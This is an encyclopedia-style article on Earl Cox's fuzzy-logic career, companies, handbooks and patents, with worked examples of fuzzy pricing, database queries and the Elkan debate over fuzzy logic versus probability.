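# Earl Cox, fuzzy-logic author and co-writer of Beyond Humanity

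## Earl Cox's career and companies

Earl D. Cox is an American software founder, consultant and author who writes mainly about fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with categories that can apply to a degree. In the 1990s he wrote handbooks that taught programmers to build fuzzy systems for business. Outside that field he is best known for *Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds* (1996), in which he and the palaeontologist Gregory S. Paul forecast that machine minds would replace human intelligence. Much of the published information about his life comes from Cox himself or from companies selling his books, though patents, library catalogues and software documentation confirm some of it.

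### Fuzzy sets

Cox (1992) used the example of middle age to introduce fuzzy sets in *The Seven Noble Truths Of Fuzzy Logic*, a short article for the magazine *Computer Design*. An ordinary set, which engineers call "crisp", either contains a thing or does not. If middle age starts at 35, a person a couple of days short of that birthday is not middle-aged but will be by the end of the week. A thing can belong partly to a fuzzy set, and its degree of membership is a number from 0 to 1. In Cox's version, people's membership in the set of middle-aged people rises as they grow older and reaches 1 at forty. He put a 35-year-old's membership at 82%, or 0.82.

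Cox insisted that this number is not vague, because once someone has drawn the curve, every age has exactly one degree of membership. Drawing the curve takes judgment, but he thought experts could do it quickly and adjust the curve after running the model. He did not specify the curve for his own example. A straight line through 0.82 at age 35 and 1 at age 40 would start rising from zero at about age 12, so he presumably had in mind a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off.

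The 0.82 measures how well "middle-aged" describes a person known to be 35, so it isn't a probability either. As Cox drew the distinction, probability concerns whether a clearly defined event will happen, while fuzzy logic concerns the ambiguity in the description itself.

### The early firms and Metus Systems

In *Earl Cox*, an undated profile on the self-publishing site Blurb, Cox describes himself as the founder and president, since 1972, of three software companies. He says they applied machine intelligence, such as fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms (a search method that keeps and recombines the better candidate solutions), to optimization problems and models of behavior. His wording leaves it unclear whether he founded the first company in 1972 or only began his career then, and the earliest dated evidence of any of his companies is from 1992. He doesn't name the companies, but two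 are probably Metus Systems and Scianta Intelligence, because publishers have called him the founder of both. The third remains unidentified. He also calls himself a classical philologist and a former captain in the Army Corps of Engineers, but there is no evidence for either claim beyond his own statements.

Metus Systems, of White Plains, New York, is the first of Cox's firms whose name and location are known. He signed the 1992 article as its CEO, so it existed by April of that year, but when he started it is unknown. In November 1996 the publisher Charles River Media announced *Beyond Humanity* in a press release, which Enigl forwarded to a mailing list in *Reverse Engineering of God* (1996). The publisher called Cox the founder and president of "The Metus Systems Group" and said he consulted for many Fortune 500 companies, "including AmEx, Motorola and the FAA".

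The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government agency, not a Fortune 500 company, so nobody seems to have checked that sentence carefully. The publisher also gave no project or date for any of the three clients, and presented them as Cox's own consulting clients without saying whether they hired Metus. The claim may well be true, but it rests on a sales document for a book.

The firm's work is a little easier to establish. In the 1992 article Cox wrote that "we" had used fuzzy logic for project management, product pricing, sales forecasting, capital budgeting, demographic analysis of market share, the analysis of company acquisitions, the identification of criminals and the detection of fraud by health care providers. He named no customers. Nearly all of this is office work, which was a deliberate choice. Engineers then thought of fuzzy logic mainly as a way to control machinery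 and analyse signals, and Cox complained that the information management field had mostly ignored it. The case studies in Cox (1995), *Fuzzy Logic for Business and Industry*, cover some of the same applications, including company acquisition analysis. This makes it more likely that the list was based on working models, although a model in a textbook does not prove that there was a paying client.

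The second edition of Cox's best-known manual, *The Fuzzy Systems Handbook* (Cox, 1998), came with a CD-ROM of Metus Systems' basic fuzzy modeling software. The disc held C and C++ source code for creating and running fuzzy models, and a Visual Basic shell for making the fuzzy sets. Whether Metus ever sold this software separately is unclear. The edition appeared in October 1998 and is the last dated sign of the firm. How or when Metus closed is unknown.

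The best outside evidence for these years concerns Cox's books. Taber (1997), in *Fuzzy Logic for Business and Industry*, reviewed the 1995 volume in three pages of *SIAM Review*, a journal of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. So Cox had readers among mathematicians, whether or not the client list is reliable.

### Panacya and the patent applications of 2003

By 2001 Cox was working on software to monitor the computers behind commercial websites. On 26 October of that year, he and several co-inventors filed patent applications from a group of five on "e-service management", where an e-service is anything a company delivers to customers over the web. TREA's *Earl D. Cox*, an online list of his patents, gives 2003 publication dates for two of the five: 27 March for "Uniform data model" and 6 November for "Framework for e-service management".

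A web shop depends on servers, databases, networks and billing systems, some of which belong to other companies, and a technician who sees one of them falter cannot easily tell whether customers will notice. To address this, Cox, Negri and colleagues (2003), in *Framework for e-service management*, proposed attaching a small rule-based program, a "behavior expert", to each part of the system. Measurements from that part fill the program's variables. One group of rules compares the variables with thresholds to set the program's "states". A second group checks the states and sends out an event, which is a message that something is wrong. A local detector then analyzes the events from one system together, and a global controller combines the reports from all the systems to estimate how well the whole service is running, for example as 90%. Urgent events skip the local stage.

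Their example is a computer that tracks a shop's shoe inventory, with one behavior expert each for the operating system, the database and the inventory application. If a serious fault clears up fast enough, the local detector may not report it. If the fault persists, or if two of the three parts behave abnormally at once, the detector can report the problem to the next level. All the programs record their events in a common format, the "uniform data model" in the other 2003 application's title, so that each can read the others' findings.

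Fuzzy logic applies to the thresholds in the rules. *Behavior experts in e-service management* (Google Patents, 2002), the text of a third application in the group, gives two versions of a rule. The first switches on an alert when processor time exceeds 80. The second does so when processor time is "veryHigh", and both "veryHigh" and the resulting alert are fuzzy sets. Under the first version, a processor at 80 is fine and one at 81 is an emergency, whereas under the second the alert can increase with the load.

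A fourth application, *Adaptive feedback control in e-service management* (Cox, Wang and Qiu, 2002), added a way to correct the behavior experts themselves. If one of them keeps reporting a fault that turns out not to matter, the system makes it less sensitive to that fault. The patent as granted treats this as an optimization problem. The system's quality depends on some quantities that can be tuned, x₁ to x_N, and others that cannot, P₁ to P_M. The task is to choose the x values that maximise an estimated quality function f(x₁, …, x_N; P₁, …, P_M). The inventors acknowledge that no final solution exists, because the P values change over time and some are hidden. The aim is therefore to keep quality within an acceptable range, using a fuzzy controller to make the adjustments.

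The company behind this work was almost certainly Panacya Inc, a Maryland firm later renamed BoxTone. The published "Framework" application names no company, so the link is inferred from related filings. Its inventors state that they filed the five applications together, and they incorporate the text of each into the others. Panacya was the original owner of the adaptive-feedback patent. It also pledged the "Behavior experts" application to a bank in December 2002, which it could hardly have done without owning it. That application later lapsed after nobody answered an objection from the patent office.

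Cox's position at Panacya is less clear. He is the first-named inventor on the "Framework", "Uniform data model" and adaptive-feedback patent applications, which suggests he had a leading part in the design. But he gave an address in North Carolina, while several of his co-inventors lived in Maryland, near the company, and no job title for him has been found. He could have been a remote employee or an outside consultant. There is no sign that he founded the firm. The applications also don't show what Panacya sold or to whom, since the shops in them are only illustrations.

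### Scianta Intelligence and Scianta Analytics

Two later firms share the name Scianta, and the evidence for them is very uneven. An undated biography on Everand, an e-book subscription service, describes Cox as the founder and president of Scianta Intelligence, "a next generation machine intelligence and knowledge exploration company". It gives no founding date and names no product or customer. It credits Cox with over thirty years in software, so if those years are counted from 1972, it was written after 2002. Elsevier's shop page for the *Handbook* carries the same biography, so the two pages count as one source, very likely written by Cox or with his help. None of the patents in TREA's list belongs to Scianta Intelligence.

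The same biography makes larger claims, among them that Cox was "a pioneer of Internet-based technologies" and that he pioneered the combination of fuzzy neural systems with genetic algorithms and case-based reasoning (solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one). The Panacya applications show that he was working on internet systems in 2001, but not that he was early, and they have no bearing on the second claim. It is safest to treat these claims as promotional, though based on some real work.

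Scianta Analytics is much better documented because it had a large partner, Splunk, which sells software for searching computer logs. *Extreme Search Visualization* (2018), an entry in Splunk's app catalogue, Splunkbase, credits the product Extreme Search to Scianta Analytics and Splunk jointly. Splunk made the product part of Enterprise Security, its application for security teams. Extreme Search recognisably applied Cox's subject of 1992 to security logs. It let an analyst search with words such as "high" instead of fixed counts, and the meaning of the word could change with the circumstances. In the example on Splunkbase, a high number of login attempts at nine on a Monday morning is unlikely to be the same as a high number at two on a Sunday morning. Splunk's *Extreme Search* documentation likewise describes the commands as a way to build thresholds from the data and replace event counts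 with natural language.

Extreme Search did not last. The helper app listed in the catalogue was last updated in November 2018, and Splunk has since archived it. On Splunk's user forum, urbach reported in *How do enable Extreme Search command in ES App?* that the commands had disappeared after an update to Enterprise Security 5.3.1. A Splunk employee replied that the company's Machine Learning Toolkit had replaced them. Another user objected that the replacement came only with version 6.0, which would mean that urbach's commands were missing for some other reason.

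Customers of Enterprise Security thus had Cox's kind of fuzzy search. Scianta Analytics's own customers and founding year are unknown. The company was applying for patents on "cognitive modeling" by September 2016, and TREA lists three granted to it in 2021 and 2022. A fourth application from the same group, published under Scianta's name in 2018, became a patent in July 2024 with the security company Blue Voyant as its owner. The firm itself may also have changed hands by then.

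Cox is again listed as an inventor, with no job title. Michael E. Cormier is the first-named inventor on every granted patent in TREA's list, including eight that belong to Splunk. Cormier was also one of the five inventors on the 2001 "Framework" application, so his collaboration with Cox dates back to the Panacya work. Patent Leaderboard's *Earl D. Cox* lists three more co-inventors on the 2024 patent, William E. Thackrey, Joseph McGlynn and Harry Gardner. Any of them, or Cox, might have run the company. No document connecting Scianta Analytics to Scianta Intelligence has surfaced, though the shared name suggests they may be the same firm renamed.

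### Errors in the databases

Automatic indexes need to be read as carefully as the biographies. TREA's list of granted patents starts in 2015 and leaves out the adaptive-feedback patent, so it would suggest that Cox became an inventor much later than he did. Rankless' *Earl Cox*, a citation index, includes work that isn't his. It lists five papers with 560 citations, in journals that include *Poultry Science* and *IEEE Spectrum*, but at least one of the papers is by a different Earl Cox, who studied chickens. The total can't be used to measure the fuzzy-logic author's influence until someone separates the two men's papers.

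## How Cox taught readers to build fuzzy systems

Fuzzy logic became known for machine control through projects of the 1980s and early 1990s. York University's *lecture 2* (2010), a set of course notes, traces its industrial use to 1980, when a Copenhagen firm used a fuzzy system to oversee a cement kiln. Hitachi used a fuzzy system to control a subway in Sendai in 1988, and Japanese companies then put fuzzy logic into hundreds of appliances and electronics products. Cox's two handbooks of the 1990s are mostly instructions for using the same technique in business.

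*The Fuzzy Systems Handbook* came out in February 1994 with a foreword by Lotfi Zadeh, who had developed fuzzy logic in the 1960s. Cox assumed no knowledge of the subject and included a DOS diskette with all the book's examples in C++. The case studies cover fraud detection, managed health care, entropy and metallurgical analysis, and only the last is close to factory work. Several chapters cover problems that programmers meet after the first demonstration works, such as combining the views of several experts, checking that a model is stable, and installing and maintaining it.

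Cox added chapters on two more kinds of model for the 750-page second edition, published in 1998. Fuzzy cognitive maps are diagrams of causes and effects in which each link has a strength. ME-OWA is a method for choosing among alternatives that people have ranked only roughly. The accompanying disc held ready-made models for pricing, project management and risk assessment. Cox wrote the manual for people building systems for business, public policy, government and research.

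Cox published *Fuzzy Logic for Business and Industry* (1995) between the two editions, with another 600 pages and two more disks. Its case studies include new product development, just-in-time inventory, the safety and suitability of investment portfolios, drug dosage and organizational behavior. Bart Kosko, whom Cox had called one of the most profound thinkers in the field, wrote the foreword and an appendix on his own version of the method. The chapters on fuzzy database queries and automatic rule-finding cover subjects that Cox returned to in his later work.

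The publisher of the *Handbook* advertised the second edition with extracts from two reviews of the first. The reviewer for *Byte* magazine praised Cox for providing a complete modeling system with its source code. A reviewer in *Control Engineering Practice* contrasted the book with many textbooks and called it "a very impressive computer-oriented guide". Both reviewers valued it as a practical guide for people who build systems, but the publisher chose these extracts, so they can't show how critics received the book as a whole.

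### From fuzzy sets to a price

A fuzzy model starts and ends with ordinary numbers. Microprocessor Report's *Fuzzy Logic Enters Mainstream* (1992) describes a home heating system that converts a temperature of 55°F into degrees of membership in sets such as "cold" and "cool". It then applies rules such as "if the temperature is cold, increase the heat greatly" and converts the fuzzy result into a heater setting. A pricing model goes through the same stages.

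The builder begins by drawing the fuzzy sets, as in Cox's example of middle age. Neighboring sets should overlap, so that a value near a boundary belongs partly to both. The builder can then adapt a set without redrawing it by applying a hedge, a word such as "very" or "somewhat" that changes the set's shape by a fixed formula. Usually, "very" squares each degree of membership and "somewhat" takes its square root. Cox's 35-year-old, who is middle-aged to degree 0.82, is therefore very middle-aged to degree 0.67 and somewhat middle-aged to degree 0.91. Both hedges leave degrees of 0 and 1 unchanged.

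The next step is to write the fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions and conclusions are fuzzy sets. Each rule applies to the degree that its conditions hold. If two conditions are joined by "and", the program takes the smaller of their degrees. For "or" it takes the larger, and for "not" it subtracts the condition's degree from 1.

Here is an illustration, which is not one of Cox's own. A shop prices a lamp with two rules:

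- If demand is strong and the competitor's price is high, charge 20 dollars.
- If demand is not strong, charge 10 dollars.

Suppose demand is strong to degree 0.7 and the competitor's price is high to degree 0.6. The first rule applies to degree 0.6, the smaller of the two numbers, and the second applies to degree 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. In an ordinary program, demand would be either strong or not and at most one of these rules would fire, but a fuzzy model applies both at once and has to reconcile their results.

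If the conclusions are fuzzy sets, such as "about 20 dollars", a common method is to cut off each set's curve at the degree to which its rule applies. The program then lays the cut curves over each other and keeps the higher one at every price. Defuzzification turns the combined curve into one ordinary number, usually its centroid, or balance point:

z* = ∫ z μ(z) dz / ∫ μ(z) dz

Here z is a possible price and μ(z) is the height of the combined curve at that price. When each rule's conclusion is a single number, as in the lamp example, the formula reduces to an average of the conclusions, weighted by the rules' degrees:

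(0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10) / (0.6 + 0.3) = 15 / 0.9 = 16.67 dollars

If demand rises a little and is strong to degree 0.75, the second rule's degree falls to 0.25 and the price moves to $17.06. With a crisp definition of strong demand, the price would stay the same and then jump. The encyclopedia article *Fuzzy Logic* attributes the popularity of fuzzy controllers to this smoothness and to rules that people can read and adjust by trial and error, and both advantages also apply to pricing.

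The result also depends on choices the method leaves open. Suppose the two conclusions are triangular sets instead, each peaking at its price and falling to zero five dollars either side. Cutting them off at 0.6 and 0.3 and taking the centroid gives 16.22 dollars, not 16.67. Fuzzy logic doesn't determine which price is better. Cox advised running the model and then adjusting the sets, which works if the builder has past results or an expert's judgment to compare with the output.

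### The "Seven Noble Truths"

Cox had already argued for this way of working in his 1992 article. With each of the seven "truths", he sought to correct a belief he thought was holding fuzzy logic back. The first three are that fuzzy logic is not itself vague, that it differs from probability and that fuzzy sets are easy to design. In the fourth, Cox argued that fuzzy systems are stable, easy to tune and can be validated in the same way as conventional ones. In the fifth, he saw neural networks as complementary to fuzzy systems but harder to inspect, because a developer can read a fuzzy system's rules, adjust its sets and get an explanation of its answers. The sixth is that fuzzy logic "ain't just process control anymore", and the seventh is that it will not solve all of AI's problems.

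Cox supported the first truth with logic and history. The logic is sound, because when every degree is either 0 or 1, the formulas for "and", "or" and "not" give the same results as ordinary true-or-false logic, which is therefore a special case. His historical support is weaker. He credited the Greek philosopher Heraclitus with a rudimentary many-valued logic, but the saying that everything is in flux is thin evidence for that.

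The second and fourth truths contain claims that other researchers disputed within two years.

### Fuzziness and probability

The dispute peaked with a conference paper by Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1993) argued that fuzzy logic worked in controllers because they were simple, and that its technical limitations would matter as systems grew. The magazine *IEEE Expert* then published a revised version under the same title, with a long set of replies (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994). Neither Elkan nor his critics were writing about Cox, but their arguments bear directly on his second truth.

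Two contributors, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, thought that any program meant to reason as people do must use probability. They imagined that John Doe's airplane had crashed and nobody knew whether he had survived. A fuzzy program might assign 0.5 to "John Doe is alive". It must then assign 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to "John Doe is dead". It must also assign the smaller of the two values, again 0.5, to "John Doe is both dead and alive", which any sensible person would give zero.

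Cox's distinction handles this example quite well. The statement that John Doe is alive is either true or false, and we are only unsure which, so a degree of membership is the wrong kind of number to use. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets made the same distinction in their reply to Elkan. They thought it reasonable to say that a man 1.75 meters tall is tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5. For true-or-false statements they recommended possibility theory, a related method that rates how possible a statement is. If nothing is known, being alive and being dead each have a possibility of 1, while being both has a possibility of 0. That amounts to answering "I don't know", which is what deSilva and Attikiouzel wanted from a rational respondent.

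Elkan doubted that the line was so clear. He suggested that the degree to which 1.80 meters is "tall" might be the probability that someone would describe a person of that height as tall. Cox's 0.82 could likewise mean that 82% of people would call a 35-year-old middle-aged. But the probability of being both middle-aged and not middle-aged is always zero, whereas the fuzzy formulas give 0.18. Cox was therefore right that fuzzy logic isn't probability under another name, though he didn't address whether 0.18 is a useful answer.

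Cox's own examples also show how hard it is to separate vagueness from probability. The sample rule in the 1992 article is that if age is middle-aged, "then weight is usually quite heavy". "Quite heavy" is vague, but "usually" refers to how often something happens, which is a matter of probability. Fraud detection, one of the applications Cox listed, also involves both. A doctor's bills can be unusually high to a degree, but the doctor either committed fraud or didn't, and the investigator doesn't yet know which. Zadeh acknowledged the difficulty in his reply to Elkan. He wrote that controllers mainly have to cope with imprecision, while systems that replace an expert face both imprecision and uncertainty, and that fuzzy logic solved only some of the resulting problems. Cox took on these harder problems when he moved from machines to offices.

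Elkan's best-known argument was a theorem. He took the formulas for "and", "or" and "not" and added one requirement, that logically equivalent statements must have the same degree of truth. Consider two ways of saying "if the customer is loyal, the order is large":

- It is not the case that the customer is loyal and the order is not large.
- The order is large, or the customer is not loyal and the order is not large.

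In ordinary logic these are equivalent. But if the customer is loyal to degree 0 and the order is large to degree 0.5, the first statement is true to degree 1 and the second to degree 0.5. Elkan proved that if such pairs must always have the same degree of truth, then any two statements have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1. The system then allows only two values, which defeats the purpose of fuzzy logic.

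Zadeh and several others replied that fuzzy logicians had never accepted the extra requirement. Rewriting the first statement as the second relies on the law of excluded middle, by which "the order is large or it is not" is always completely true. Fuzzy logic drops that law on purpose. Elkan answered that people who write rules would naturally make such substitutions, perhaps without noticing. The argument continued after the magazine issue, and Bělohlávek and Klir (2007), in *On Elkan's theorems*, were still clarifying what he had proved. The theorem gives Cox's readers a practical reason to be careful, since a programmer who tidies up fuzzy rules by ordinary logic may change the model's output, but it does not refute anything in his article.

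Another of Elkan's examples is closer to the everyday work of an expert system. Suppose the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the smaller number gives 0.5 for "watermelon", although the two clues support each other and should make the conclusion stronger. Dubois, Prade and Smets objected that if being a watermelon means being red inside and green outside, probability would not allow more than 0.5 either. Oscar Garcia, another contributor, suggested writing a separate rule for each clue. That is sensible advice, but the person writing the rules has to know that the clues reinforce each other, because the formula for "and" doesn't account for this.

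Elkan thought that tuning could make up for such arbitrary formulas in small systems. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University offered some evidence from Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s. When researchers made its measures of uncertainty much coarser, it solved the same cases as well as before, because its medical knowledge was strong enough to settle them. If the same holds for business models, Cox's instruction to adjust the sets after a trial run may matter more than the formulas he taught. A model's success would then be little evidence that fuzzy logic is the right theory of vagueness. Phil Serchuk reached a similar position in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*. He rejected Elkan's sharp division between controllers and expert systems, but held that supporters of fuzzy logic still needed to give a positive argument for using it.

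Elkan's survey of applications was a bigger problem for Cox's claim that the field had moved beyond machine control. He searched databases covering more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of an expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. His critics named several, including the medical program Cadiag-2, but Elkan found that most were prototypes, programming tools or systems still in trials. A consultant's confidential work for companies would not appear in such a search, so Cox's pricing and fraud models may well have been in use. A table of fuzzy-logic products in the same issue lists Metus, from Cox's company, as a development system that ran under DOS, but it does not show that any business relied on a model built with Metus.

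### Counting the rules

In his fourth truth, Cox wrote that fuzzy systems "routinely show a one or two order of magnitude reduction in rules", meaning ten to a hundred times fewer. He explained that fuzzy logic handles "all the interlocking degrees of freedom" at once. He did not name a system that anyone had built both with and without fuzzy logic, or say what kind of conventional program he was using for comparison.

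There is some support for the claim. Elkan himself reported that typical fuzzy controllers had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20, orders of magnitude fewer than traditional AI systems. He thought this was largely because the controllers had simpler jobs. Their rules link sensor readings directly to settings, without the chains of reasoning that a diagnosis or a schedule requires. Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center disagreed. He attributed the small number of rules directly to the fuzzy sets, since each set covers a wide range of values and the program blends the conclusions in between. Zadeh made the same point, but neither of them compared how many rules the two methods needed for the same problem.

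A simple example shows how Cox's figures could arise. Suppose a crisp model needs 20 narrow bands for each input to avoid large jumps, while a fuzzy model needs only five overlapping sets. With two inputs, covering every combination takes 400 crisp rules or 25 fuzzy ones, a 16-fold reduction. With three inputs, it takes 8,000 or 125, a 64-fold reduction. Both reductions fall within Cox's range.

But few programmers would write 8,000 rules. They would use an equation, or a coarser table with ordinary interpolation between its entries, and much of the advantage would disappear. In the Electronic Design column *What's All This Fuzzy Logic Stuff, Anyhow?*, an engineer made a similar complaint about an article that compared a smooth fuzzy train controller with a conventional one that threw passengers off their seats. The engineer pointed out that electric trains had run smoothly since the 1890s.

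The number of fuzzy rules also grows quickly as inputs are added. With five sets per input, six inputs would require 15,625 rules to cover every combination. Elkan cited Kosko, who wrote the foreword to Cox's second book, as recognizing this exponential growth, and doubted that interpolation could reduce the number of rules by much more than a factor of ten. Combs and Andrews (1998), in *Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration*, likewise described exponential growth as a property of conventional fuzzy rules, and proposed a different arrangement to avoid it. Builders can leave out combinations that never occur, but they can do this in crisp models too. A tenfold reduction is believable for a model with a few inputs and smooth behavior, but the only support for a routine hundredfold reduction is Cox's own claim.

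## Fuzzy queries, rule induction and search patents

In his handbooks of the 1990s, Cox mostly assumed that an expert would write the rules. *Fuzzy Modeling and Genetic Algorithms for Data Mining and Exploration* (Cox, 2005) started instead from a company's stored records. It taught readers to search a database with words such as "tall", extract rules from past data and tune a fuzzy model with a genetic algorithm. Cox and two colleagues later patented a version of the search method, and Splunk built it into a security product.

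### Queries in words

Most business databases use SQL, whose "where" statement picks out records that meet a condition. As Hudec and Vučetić point out, SQL can't handle an imprecise condition such as "tall" or report how closely a record matches it. Cox proposed fuzzy versions of "where" and "having", which filters groups of records.

Cox used a table of six customers to show how to search for people who are tall and heavy. If, for illustration, tall means at least six feet and heavy means at least 200 pounds, the only match is Sanders, at 6'2" and 215 pounds. Freeman misses by two inches and Cassey by 12 pounds.

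A fuzzy query instead gives every customer a score. A programmer working from the book published one version in a blog post, *Fuzzy Queries on top of CLSQL* (2005). Membership in "tall" rises in a straight line from 0 at 4'6" to 1 at six feet, and membership in "heavy" rises from 0 at 182 pounds to 1 at 220. The program averages the two degrees of membership to get a compatibility index, which measures how well the record fits the query. The last column below uses the smaller degree instead of the average.

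| Customer | Height | Weight (lb) | Tall | Heavy | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 6'2" | 215 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Freeman | 5'10" | 202 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Cassey | 6'1" | 188 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Miller | 5'11" | 157 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| O'Malley | 5'5" | 163 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Jackson | 5'3" | 170 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

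The programmer set the threshold at 0.5, which let through Sanders, Freeman and Cassey. In the same chapter, Cox also reported a fuzzy query that found three candidates where SQL had found one. He argued that the fuzzy query matched the intent behind the search, and that SQL becomes more brittle with each added column because every extra condition can exclude a near miss.

An SQL query for people of at least 5'10" and 185 pounds would return the same three customers, so finding three instead of one is not in itself better. But the SQL query would not show that Sanders fits much better than Cassey. Cox thought this ranking mattered most in very large files, where an analyst can use the index to filter the results.

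Cox let the analyst choose between the average and the minimum. With the average, Cassey's height makes up for a weight that barely counts as heavy, but with the minimum, Cassey would fail at the same threshold. The minimum is the usual formula for "and" in practical query systems, according to *Construction of Fuzzy Sets and Applying Aggregation Operators*.

### Rules from past data

A query only finds records, so Cox turned to rule induction to build models that can make predictions. This method automatically extracts if-then rules from past data. The analyst has to name an outcome, such as temperature, and the variables that might predict it, such as the month.

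Li-Xin Wang and Jerry Mendel published a well-known procedure for this in 1992. For each record, the program finds the fuzzy set that each value fits best. One reading might belong to "midsummer" to degree 0.9 and to "hot" to degree 0.8. That produces the candidate rule "if it is midsummer, the temperature is hot", with a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If another record produces a rule with the same condition but a different conclusion, the program keeps the stronger rule.

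Cox printed a run in the book that looks like a variant of this procedure. Of 283 candidate rules linking months to temperatures, the program used 15, rejected 199, updated 50 and counted 24 as ambiguous. These counts add up to 288, so either the categories overlap or the scanned page has a wrong digit, as it does elsewhere.

Each of the 15 surviving rules has a number of votes, apparently the number of records supporting it, and a weight, which is roughly its share of all the candidates. The best-supported rule links the first month set to the first temperature set, with 19 votes and a weight of 0.07. Unlike Wang and Mendel's procedure, the program kept rules that disagree. A second rule for the same month set leads to a different temperature, but it has only one vote and a weight that rounds to zero. Such a rule may be noise, but the analyst can at least spot it in the printout.

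The finished model predicts with the same weighted average used for the lamp price earlier. Cox had the program calculate a compatibility index here too, as the average degree of the rules that fired. The lamp's two rules applied to degrees 0.6 and 0.3, so its price of $16.67 would have an index of 0.45. A low index is a warning that the rules fit the case poorly. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a wrong rule still gets a 1 if its conditions hold completely.

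Cox also designed a system that follows the trend in this index over many runs and can generate new rules when the data change. The new rules go through an "effectiveness filter" and a "rule tournament". If the values have drifted but the underlying pattern is much the same, he suggested adjusting the type, number and overlap of the fuzzy sets instead of generating new rules.

### Genetic tuning

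Adjusting many sets by hand is slow, and changing one can spoil the effect of another. Cox ended the book with a chapter on using a genetic algorithm to adjust the sets, after an extended example of such an algorithm solving a complicated scheduling problem.

A simple version would represent each candidate model as a list of numbers. For the customer query, the list could contain the heights at which membership in "tall" starts and finishes rising, 54 and 72 inches, and the corresponding weights for "heavy", 182 and 220 pounds. The program creates many lists, tests each against past cases and keeps the better ones. It then combines parts of those lists, makes small random changes and tests the results, repeating the process for many rounds.

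This requires a reliable way to score the candidates. An analyst can score a temperature model by its prediction error, but for a query somebody must first decide which customers should match. The algorithm may also fit accidents in the old data, so the analyst needs to hold back some records for a final test. The fuzzy set with the lowest error may no longer match what anyone means by "tall", which would undermine Cox's argument that people can read and check a fuzzy model.

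Cox did not originate the technique. In *Compact and Transparent Fuzzy Models and Classifiers Through Iterative Complexity Reduction*, Roubos and Setnes (2001) had already reported that genetic algorithms made fuzzy models more accurate. They started with more local models than they needed and used a genetic algorithm to help find the redundant parts, which kept the result readable.

### The 2015 patent

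Nine years after the book, Cox returned to queries in words, this time for computer logs, in *Facilitating Execution of Conceptual Queries Containing Qualitative Search Terms* (Cormier, Thackrey and Cox, 2015). The inventors applied for this patent in July 2014, and the US patent office granted it to Splunk a year later as patent 9,087,090. They complained that analysts must translate a phrase like "unusually long response time" into a number before they can search, although the right number differs between midday and the middle of the night.

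Most of the ideas are familiar from Cox's books, though much of the vocabulary is new. A "concept" is a fuzzy set with a name, such as "ontime". The compatibility index of a value is its degree of membership in that set. A "context" groups the concepts for one attribute. In the example for arrival times, the concepts are "unusual", "early", "ontime", "late" and "unacceptable". These overlap, so a train nine minutes late can be somewhat on time and somewhat late. Hedges change a concept's shape, as they do in the books, and users can stack them or add synonyms, such as "darn" for "very".

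If a query has several such terms, the system combines their scores and accepts the log entry if the result meets a threshold. Suppose an analyst searches for long response times and high error counts, and one entry scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second. With a threshold of 0.6, the entry passes if the system averages the scores, since (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, but it would fail if the system used the minimum, 0.5.

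Cormier and colleagues named only two ways to combine the scores, an ordinary average and an average that gives more weight to terms earlier in the query. The patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, include both averages but not the minimum. The inventors did not fix the weights. If the first term counted for three quarters, the entry above would score 0.725, but only 0.575 with the terms in the opposite order. Reversing the query would therefore turn a match into a rejection, which would surprise anyone who expects "long and high" to mean the same as "high and long".

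The inventors gave 0.2 as an example of a threshold. That threshold would accept all six people in the customer table as "tall and heavy" if applied to their average scores, including Jackson at 5'3" and 170 pounds. If applied to their minimum scores, it would accept only Sanders and Freeman. A low threshold may suit a first pass through a log, but when scores are averaged it can admit entries that don't fit one of the terms at all.

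The fuzzy terms, the averaged index and the threshold were all in the 2005 book. The patent's additions mostly concern how to run such queries on a large and changing collection of logs:

- The system stores each concept as an array of points, for example 256 of them, so that it can look up a score quickly instead of calculating it.
- A context can have separate versions for different classes, such as Windows and Linux machines, and the system picks the right one for each entry.
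- The system can redraw a context from recent data, using either the lowest and highest values or the average and standard deviation.
- An exact number in a query becomes a narrow fuzzy set, by default 2.5% either side, so that it can be combined with the other terms.

The inventors said that nobody had yet applied fuzzy logic effectively in practical query systems for large data sets. Fuzzy searching itself was older, and the patent examiner cited a 1993 paper on it by Gloria Bordogna and a colleague. The references include a 1992 article by Cox but not his 2005 book, even though it is closer to the invention.

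### Twelve patents, three owners

Cox is an inventor on twelve patents granted from 2015 to 2024, and TREA lists their owners as follows.

| Patent | Granted | Subject | Listed owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,087,090 | July 2015 | Queries with qualitative terms | Splunk |
| 9,129,041 | September 2015 | Updating a context | Splunk |
| 10,095,741 | October 2018 | Updating contexts and processing queries | Splunk |
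| 10,242,109 | March 2019 | Queries specific to a class | Splunk |
| 10,268,652 | April 2019 | Matching log data with network data | Splunk |
| 11,017,298 | May 2021 | Cognitive modeling | Scianta Analytics |
| 11,042,545 | June 2021 | Class-specific queries using context | Splunk |
| 11,238,350 | February 2022 | Cognitive modeling | Scianta Analytics |
| 11,348,016 | May 2022 | Cognitive modeling | Scianta Analytics |
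| 11,354,365 | June 2022 | Aggregate compatibility indices | Splunk |
| 11,748,351 | September 2023 | Queries specific to a class | Splunk |
| 12,039,413 | July 2024 | Cognitive modeling | Blue Voyant |

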